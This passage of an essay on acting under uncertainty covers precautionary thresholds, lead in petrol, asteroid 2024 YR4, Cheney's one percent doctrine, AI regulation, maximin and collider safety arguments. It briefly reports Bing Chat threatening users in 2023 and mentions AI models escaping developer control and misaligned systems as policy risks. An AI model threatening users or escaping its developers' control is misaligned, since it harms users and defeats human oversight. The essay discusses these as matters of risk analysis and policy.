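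Who bears the burden of a precaution also matters. If health officials spend one minute taking the temperature of each of 43,200 airline passengers, they use up thirty days of other people's time, the same amount as if they locked one passenger in a room for thirty days because she might be infected. The passengers who have their temperature taken have little to complain about, but the confined passenger can object that the officials have put the whole burden on her, and her complaint gets stronger as the chance that she is infected gets smaller. The officials can answer part of it by paying her and testing her every day, and they should let her out as soon as they have good evidence that she is well.

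All of this counts against torture, which is severe, irreversible and done to a particular person. Doubt about the person's guilt also raises the expected harm of the act itself, which doubt about a danger doesn't do for an ordinary precaution. Suppose an attack would kill 2,000 people, and torturing a guilty suspect has a 10% chance of preventing it, while torturing an innocent one has none. Suppose also, for illustration, that torturing a guilty person is as bad as 20 deaths and torturing an innocent one is as bad as 500.

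| Chance that the suspect is guilty | Expected lives saved | Expected badness of the torture, in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 44 |
| 50% | 100 | 260 |

When the chance that a suspect is guilty falls from 95% to 50%, the expected benefit of torturing them falls by almost half and the expected harm rises nearly sixfold. If the police are instead closing a railway station, and become half as confident that anybody is planning to attack it, the expected benefit of closing it falls by half, but passengers miss no more trains than before. Lack of proof is therefore a stronger objection to torturing the suspect than to closing the station.

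As in the ticking bomb case, doubt does not rule out torture for every possible attack. With these weights, torturing someone who is 50% likely to be guilty would be worthwhile if the attack would kill more than 5,200 people.

### Lead in petrol

Some laws and treaties reject the demand for certainty. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, its version of the precautionary principle, tells governments not to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

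Principle 15 is less demanding than it may sound. A minister who insists on being 95% sure before acting could claim to comply, because she is not asking for full certainty. The principle also gives no minimum probability, and it covers only "cost-effective" measures. Nobody can tell whether a measure against an uncertain danger is cost-effective without some idea of how probable the danger is. So the principle rules out one bad excuse for delay but leaves governments to work out the threshold for action themselves.

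An American court had dealt with a harder form of the question sixteen years before Rio. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate petrol additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973, the agency ordered refiners to phase down the lead in petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and several other companies sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm.

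It was hard to prove that exhaust fumes had made any particular child ill, because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint. The companies won at first. According to *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case summary from the Environmental Law Reporter, the court then vacated that decision and reheard the case before its full bench, which upheld the regulations by a close vote in March 1976.

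The D.C. Circuit majority in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* held that the agency could assess the risk of harm and, if the risk was significant, act to prevent it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A man who drives through a playground at sixty miles an hour endangers the children even if he hits none of them. The majority also declined to set a required probability, reasoning that a less likely harm could endanger the public as much as a more likely one if it was more severe. This is very close to the reasoning behind the action threshold, although the judges put no numbers on it.

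They also deferred heavily to the agency's reading of the law. This mattered because a court that does not defer can make officials prove their case all over again, instead of asking only whether they judged the evidence reasonably. The ruling seems right in hindsight, since the lead in Americans' blood fell along with the lead in their petrol. But it would have been right even if the lead had turned out to be harmless, because waiting longer would have kept exposing children to a possible danger.

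Acting against a danger can also cause harm, as the replacement of lead in gasoline shows. McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, describes how methyl tertiary-butyl ether became the oil industry's preferred substitute for lead in the 1980s and 1990s. It was fairly cheap and reduced the pollutants that cause smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States.

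Anyone weighing a precaution should count harms like this one, even when they are uncertain. It would be inconsistent to act on a 5% chance that lead is poisoning people and ignore a 5% chance that its replacement will. But the episode is a poor argument for having left the lead in. McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the MTBE crisis. At those points, officials needed to take precautions against the substitute too.

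### Two ways to treat a one percent chance

Astronomers use a numerical threshold. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an asteroid has a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth and is more than 10 metres across (IAWN, 2024). If the asteroid is also larger than 50 metres, a second body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), considers whether to send a spacecraft to deflect it.

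The asteroid 2024 YR4 met both conditions within weeks of its discovery in December 2024. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, it led IAWN to issue its first threat warning. The warning, sent on 29 January 2025, concerned a possible impact in December 2032. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records that the group decided it was too early for immediate action and agreed to keep watching.

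The estimated chance of an impact rose to about 3% in February, but *Asteroid 2024 YR4 No Longer a Significant Impact Threat* (Marchand, 2025) reported that the European Space Agency had put it at 0.001% by late that month. Seed Daily had pointed out, while the estimate was still rising, that such estimates often rise and then fall. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere through a long strip of space that includes the Earth. If the strip is 100 Earths long, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. Better observations may shorten it to 33 Earths, which raises the chance to 3%. Further observations shorten the strip again, and the Earth usually turns out to lie outside it.

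The miss does not show that the warning was a mistake. If astronomers estimate probabilities well, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3% chance of hitting the Earth will miss. The warning was worthwhile because acting on it required so little effort. People mostly responded by pointing telescopes at the asteroid, which was also the quickest way to find out whether it was dangerous.

Waiting would have been much riskier if astronomers had not worked out that spring whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, because they did not expect to see it again until 2028. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* explains that this would have left only four years to prepare. Experts thought even eight years were too few for a mission to push it off course. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope showed that the asteroid was about 60 metres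 across, large enough to wreck a city. A government that insisted on near-certainty before funding a spacecraft might therefore have reached it only when evacuation was the one option left.

After astronomers ruled out an impact with the Earth, 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers ruled that out too with new observations in February 2026. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon in 2032 and will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

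Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, wanted to use the same probability very differently. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

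Cheney was right that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack could justify urgent and expensive work. A nuclear weapon detonated in a large city might kill 500,000 people, and a 1% chance of that is 5,000 expected deaths. An official who ignored the threat because nobody had proved it would be making the health minister's mistake with a huge number of lives at stake.

But a small chance of disaster cannot justify everything that certainty would. In the flu example, the vaccine is worth up to $5 billion if the chance of a pandemic is 1%, and up to $500 billion if a pandemic is certain. A minister who followed Cheney would be willing to pay a hundred times too much for the vaccine or, if the response were a war, to accept a hundred times too many deaths.

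The doctrine also leads to contradictory conclusions when a response has dangers of its own. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile government will give terrorists a nuclear weapon, and a 1% chance that invading its country will let terrorists steal one in the confusion. Someone who treats both as certain has to invade to prevent the first and stay out to prevent the second. If she treats only the first as certain, she favors invasion by ignoring an equally likely danger.

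Cheney and the landlord make opposite mistakes by rounding off a probability. The landlord treats a probability below 100% as zero, while Cheney treats 1% as 100%. Neither then has to consider the downsides of his response. The asteroid network also acts at 1%, but only by writing a letter.

### Evidence about AI

Governments now face these questions about artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote with more than 100 other experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first.

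The dilemma is sharpest when the measure itself could do serious harm. Forbidding companies to train stronger systems might delay new medicines, and a government that did it unnecessarily would do real damage. Requiring a company to tell the authorities that it is training such a system adds only a little paperwork, and it is hard to see what evidence a government should need before requiring it.

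Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They draw the opposite conclusion about process regulation, because many process rules produce the missing evidence.

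They list fifteen measures, including registering powerful systems, assessing their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such measures are like testing the chickens in the flu example, which makes the minister more likely to learn the truth in time. If she is going to wait, raising the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90% reduces the expected cost by about $10 billion. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but the example shows why a government that wants to wait for evidence should be especially willing to pay for gathering it.

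Casper and colleagues also doubt that the evidence will emerge on its own. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, and lawyers routinely advise them not to put dangers in writing. A politician who demands proof of harm but lets companies withhold the relevant facts may wait a very long time for that proof.

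Their comparison with the tobacco industry is more contentious. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with recent statements about AI that sound similar. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

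It is sometimes reasonable to demand certainty before acting against a danger, as the cathedral tower and the criminal court show. The fact that tobacco companies asked for evidence in bad faith also doesn't show that people are wrong to ask for it about AI. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating all advocates of evidence-based policy alike. One prominent group of these advocates, which includes the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. The action threshold implies the same when *C* is large, so the two sides may disagree less about standards of proof than about which policies are costly.

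Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their list of measures. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They answer that the leading companies have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones. This is a fair answer for large companies, but a small one may find an outside risk assessment much harder to afford. The second objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, and that a democracy does not need protection from its own knowledge. This is convincing as long as policymakers read the evidence well. Someone who expects them to panic at the first alarming report can still object, but the harm from that panic would have to be large to outweigh the value of knowing.

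A dispute in October 2026 concerned a much more coercive measure, a government order to block an AI model. Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes the bill's test in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an article for The Next Web. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and prove its case there.

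Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the general approach by arguing that halting a model is a substantial power and that the law should guard it against abuse (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody uses it when it is needed. His concern about abuse is reasonable, because the order would apply to a single company, and an administration might threaten one to punish a company it disliked.

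The critics' main complaint was that the draft set the bar too high. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model, whereas the judges in the lead case had deferred to the agency. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would be unlikely to forget that harm after the department had spent days describing it, but requiring her to weigh *C* without mentioning *e* × *L* makes her more likely to set the threshold too high.

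No single standard of proof could suit every case the draft covers. Suppose blocking a model for a month would cost $500 million and prevent 90% of the expected damage. If the damage would be $1 billion, the smallest amount that counts, blocking is worth the cost when the probability of damage is above about 56%. The usual standard in civil courts, that a claim is more likely than not to be true, would be about right. If the damage would be $100 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and the civil standard would be about ninety times too high.

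Requiring that a risk be imminent makes sense when people can stop the harm at the last moment, because they can go on learning until then. It makes much less sense when prevention takes longer than the warning allows. An asteroid due to hit in eight years is not imminent, but that may already be too little time to deflect it. If a developer publishes the files needed to run a model, anyone can copy them, and a court that waits until someone is about to misuse a copy will be too late to stop the files from spreading.

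Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo. Cimino's worry about abuse would be serious if such an order lasted indefinitely, but less so if it expired after a week or two unless the department produced better evidence. A short order does the developer relatively little harm, so weaker evidence can justify it, just as the police can arrest someone on evidence too weak to convict them.

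## What if nobody can say how probable the catastrophe is?

The health minister did not know whether a pandemic was coming, but she had an estimate to compare with her threshold. Suppose instead that a company has engineered a microbe that digests plastic and wants to release it into the sea. If the microbe is harmless, releasing it will produce $50 billion of benefits from cleaner oceans. Some biologists fear that its descendants will start to digest something marine life depends on, which would destroy the world's fisheries and leave a net loss of $10,000 billion. The government could confine the microbe to sealed tanks on land, where it would be perfectly safe but produce only $20 billion of benefits.

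Releasing the microbe has the higher expected value if the probability of disaster is below about 0.3%. But nobody has released anything like it before, and biologists have no accepted theory of how it would evolve. Three experts put the probability at 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The ordinary average of their figures is 0.37%, which favours the tanks. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three figures multiplied together) is about 0.02%, which favours the release. The real danger may also be something none of the three has thought of.

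### Odds, ranges and cluelessness

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Roulette involves risk. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) adds a middle category, bounded uncertainty, in which we know that a probability lies within some range but not where in that range. Ignorance is worse than any of these, because we cannot even list the things that might go wrong.

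Milton Friedman and other economists rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. A government that values the outcomes as above and permits the release acts as if the chance of disaster were below 0.3%. Sunstein replies that someone could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea of the real odds. This is a good reply to Friedman, but the government still has to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger disaster with the dangers of AI, argues that risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

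One old rule, which Sunstein rightly calls arbitrary, is to treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no information. If the possibilities are "disaster" and "no disaster", the microbe has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If we split "disaster" into "it destroys the fisheries" and "it eats the insulation on undersea cables", the chance rises to two-thirds, although we have learned nothing.

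It is more honest to admit that our credence is imprecise. Philosophers represent an imprecise credence as a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. Someone who cannot choose between the three experts might have a credence in disaster ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The expected value of the release then ranges from about $50 billion to about minus $50 billion, while the tanks are worth $20 billion whatever the probability of disaster.

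The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views about what to do here. On one view, there is no determinate answer. On another, the government may choose either option, because each is best on some probability in the range. If most important choices are like this, that view permits almost anything. Other theories give a definite answer by allowing for an aversion to unknown odds. For example, the government could choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which in this case is the tanks.

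A range of probabilities can be enough to decide. If the experts agreed that the probability was between 1% and 5%, the tanks would be better at every point in that range, and if they agreed that it was below 0.1%, the release would be better. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis to regulators. It fails only when the range includes the action threshold, or when the uncertainty is too great for anyone to give a useful range.

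Some philosophers think we often cannot say how probable a catastrophe is when we consider the distant future. Picking up a pen with your left hand rather than your right may, through a long chain of events, cause more typhoons over the next thousand years. Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She thinks you can treat the two chances as equal and ignore them, because you have exactly as much reason to fear typhoons from one choice as from the other. James Lenman doubts that any defensible principle allows this.

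Greaves worries more about complex cluelessness, where we have different evidence on each side and don't know how to weigh it. Cleaner seas might feed more people for centuries, or they might encourage overfishing that leaves later generations with less. When the possible effects are enormous, a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the ranking of the options. We may also be unaware of the possibilities that matter most. A neolithic farmer could not have worried that keeping cattle would one day lead to drug-resistant bacteria, because she had no concept of bacteria or drugs.

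### Estimates of extinction from AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore existing estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They are mainly concerned with burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Forecasters must therefore be able to explain any estimate used to justify a restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways they might do so.

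The forecaster could reason inductively from past cases. Car insurers do this with the records of similar drivers. Their estimates may vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough for them. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

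He could instead reason deductively from a theory. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the danger because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get bigger. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but this relies on much shakier assumptions and does not address whether anyone could control the system.

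That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork. Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting other events spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows both groups' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

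| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

We could not rely on a good track record to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports anything below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. We would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

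This is a strong argument against trusting a 1% estimate just because its author is good at predicting elections, but it gives us no reason to trust a one-in-a-million estimate either. A reader asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. They say in a note that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for political argument, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

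The disagreement in the tournament also matters less for some policies than for others. The AI experts' median is about eight times the forecasting experts', but both are high enough to justify a measure that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, and both are too low to justify one that is worth taking only if the risk is above 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible advice for measures with small downsides, but few people would buy fire insurance if they applied the same test, because it isn't worth the money when there is no chance of a fire.

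Tokson (2024) replied in the online legal magazine Lawfare with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He points out that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, including climate change and pandemics, and that the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction by dividing it into parts. They can judge how likely people are to build a superintelligent system by looking at areas where AI already outperforms people. They can judge how likely that system is to be misaligned (to pursue goals its makers do not share) by looking at existing systems that misbehave, and how likely it is to destroy us by looking at species that people and invasive animals have wiped out.

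Multiplying these estimates gives the overall risk, but people can get very different answers. Someone who puts the three parts at 90%, 50% and 50% gets a risk of about 22%. Someone who puts them at 20%, 5% and 1% gets 0.01%. Splitting the risk into parts is still useful, because these two people can see that they disagree most about whether a misaligned system would kill everyone, and look for evidence about that.

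Tokson also argues that when a new technology may cause a catastrophe and nobody knows the odds, governments should usually follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either bring you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it is hard to object to choosing B.

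Maximin is much less attractive in other cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with an option worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore recommends the rule only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls.

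1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Maximin favours keeping the microbe in tanks, and Gardiner would agree if the government cared little about the other $30 billion and had credible grounds to fear for the fisheries. The requirement that the outcomes be realistic stops people from demanding precautions against any disaster they can imagine. Hopster notes that Henry Shue, who wrote the ticking bomb case set in Paris, calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". However, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic amounts to saying that it is very improbable, so we need some knowledge of probabilities to use a rule designed for people who have none. Sunstein suggests that we may sometimes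 know that one outcome has a trivial chance without knowing the odds of the others.

Sunstein's main objection is that real precautions tend to be expensive. If removing a possible catastrophe cost only a dollar, we should pay it. But eliminating the worst that AI could do, for example, would also mean losing large gains in health and safety. A society that faced a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left to prevent lesser disasters that were 90% likely. In *Maximin* (2020), he had already called maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though he allowed for exceptions.

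Precautions can also be dangerous. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that since there are risks on all sides, anyone who tries to take precautions against all of them must forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose there were no tanks, and the plastic already in the sea might destroy the fisheries if the government left it there. Releasing the microbe and banning it would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either.

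Gardiner's conditions already exclude many of the cases Sunstein complains about, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and we lose little by avoiding it. On that view, Tokson can use maximin to support SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on AI developers, if those requirements would have cost little. To support a complete halt to AI development, he would have to argue that the lost benefits matter relatively little. Tokson accepts that AI's benefits could outweigh its harms, but someone who strictly follows maximin would not count those benefits.

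Even people who want to be cautious can disagree about which choice is cautious. In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it but will harm the animals that drink there. The harm to the animals has a value of −5, and the death of the lake has a value of −12.

| Choice | If the treatment is needed and works | If the lake will recover anyway | If the lake will die anyway |
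|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, we should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under the rival rule of minimax regret, we compare each result with the best we could have achieved in the same circumstances, and choose the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding iron acetate could leave us up to 5 worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing could leave us up to 7 worse off than adding it, so by this rule we should treat the lake. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that no single rule captures our intuitions about precaution, and that a few practices from navigation do better.

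Our reason for focusing on the worst case also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown odds. If scientists discovered that the microbe had exactly a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, a government that only disliked unknown odds could release it, but one that gave extra weight to bad outcomes might still prefer the tanks.

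### When the calculation may be wrong

Sometimes an expert does give a probability, and it is reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed. If it is flawed, we think the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. That makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

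The correction matters only when the original estimate is very low. A small chance of a flaw might turn a 10% risk into a 10.001% risk, which would hardly affect a decision. The correction could also lower the estimate if the expert had said that disaster was almost certain.

Flaws in scientific arguments are quite common. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which helps to keep it hot. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 made a modelling error. They understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because a contractor's software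 used imperial units. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared would destroy the Earth. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York relied on an analysis that put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

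The safety case did contain an error. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however unlikely its survival was, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the error turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

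The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, was that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance that his argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe if it was, the real probability would be 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>, which is 10<sup>28</sup> times higher.

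Mangano and Steven Giddings had made their published case much stronger by giving three arguments. Microscopic black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments may not be fully independent, though, since they all rely on modern physics.

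Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They supposed, for illustration, that the experiment was worth at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of destroying the planet then had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified so low a figure.

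But nobody had justified a higher one either. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 0.65. Physicists could not settle this with the formula alone, but it shows which number they needed to investigate. Ord and colleagues recommend having independent teams check the results. They also suggest that one group try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that there is a danger, and that the two then criticise each other's work.

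They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two chances cancel out. Greaves gives the same reply to simple cluelessness. This reply does not apply to the colliders, because physicists could describe how running one might destroy the Earth but had no similar account of how leaving it off might do so.

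### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists had faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. In Compton's later account, which Nautilus describes, the scientists also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans. Hans Bethe soon calculated that igniting the air was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski and others later studied the question in more detail.

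The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, quotes her report that Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Many accounts say he would have stopped the project if the odds of igniting the atmosphere were above three in a million, and continued because the calculated odds were slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe insisted that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all of igniting the atmosphere.

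Compton therefore quite possibly never set a limit. If he did, the difference between the two figures matters. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million means roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and one in three million means fewer than 800. The risk of one in a million that Ord and colleagues reach in their example would be acceptable on the first figure and three times too high on the second.

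Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain when he watched the first test in July 1945. He was right, and good physics supported him. But a calculation can rule out an event only if it is sound, and the Castle Bravo designers at the same laboratory made a serious mistake nine years later. The reason for taking any risk had also changed before the first test. Germany had surrendered in May, so stopping would no longer have meant accepting Nazi slavery.

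### Asking insurers about imaginary disasters

None of these methods helps much with dangers that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this is the central difficulty with extreme risks from AI. They propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, then commission another story.

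The idea comes from an American government programme on terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Nothing like this had ever happened in Atlanta, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered. In one of the paper's AI scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

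The underwriters would multiply how often they expected each kind of event by its average cost. An attack expected once in 200 years, at a cost of $40 billion, would add $200 million a year to the total. An analyst who looked only at past events would count it as zero. Carpenter and colleagues also hope that separating the two jobs will restrain panic, because an underwriter who did not write a frightening story can more easily judge it nearly impossible.

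The proposal seems useful for finding weak points, since a story about a poisoned subway may suggest where to put a detector. Its probabilities are harder to trust. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked only for their losses, not for the chance of an attack. Car insurers correct their estimates when claims arrive, but most imagined disasters will never produce any claims. A precise story is also far less probable than the general kind of event it represents, so the underwriters have to price radioactive car bombs in general rather than one at a particular place and time. However many stories people write, the total leaves out everything they have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues admit this and warn that an analyst who has speculated a lot may become overconfident about what remains.

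### What should the government do with the microbe?

The table applies each approach to the choice between releasing the microbe and keeping it in tanks.

| Approach | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three experts | Depends on the average | 0.37% favours the tanks and 0.02% the release |
| Use the whole range and compare the lowest expected values | Tanks | $20 billion against about −$50 billion |
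| Maximin | Tanks | The worst outcome is a gain of $20 billion, not a loss of $10,000 billion |
| Minimax regret | Tanks | The most we could regret is $30 billion, not $10,020 billion |
| Correct the most optimistic expert for model error | Tanks, if her argument has a 5% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 10% | The total risk is about 0.5% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's test | Release, with any monitoring that would be worthwhile anyway | The tanks give up $30 billion if the danger is negligible |
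| Scenarios and underwriting | Depends on the estimates | They could put the risk on either side of 0.3% |

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI and might treat a microbe differently, since biologists know something about how microbes evolve. Their test is also riskier here than for a product a company could recall. Monitoring might reveal that the microbe had started to destroy the fisheries, but nobody could then remove it from the sea. If the government uses the tanks while underwriters study the scenarios, it can still release the microbe later.

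The tanks win so often because they are safe and still provide 40% of the benefit. Without them, the government would have to choose between the microbe and the plastic. If the plastic might also destroy the fisheries, neither worst-case rule would help it choose, because each option could end in the same disaster while the other avoided it. The biologists might still be able to say which option was more likely to destroy the fisheries, even if they could not give a probability for either.

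## Should tiny probabilities of enormous harm count in full?

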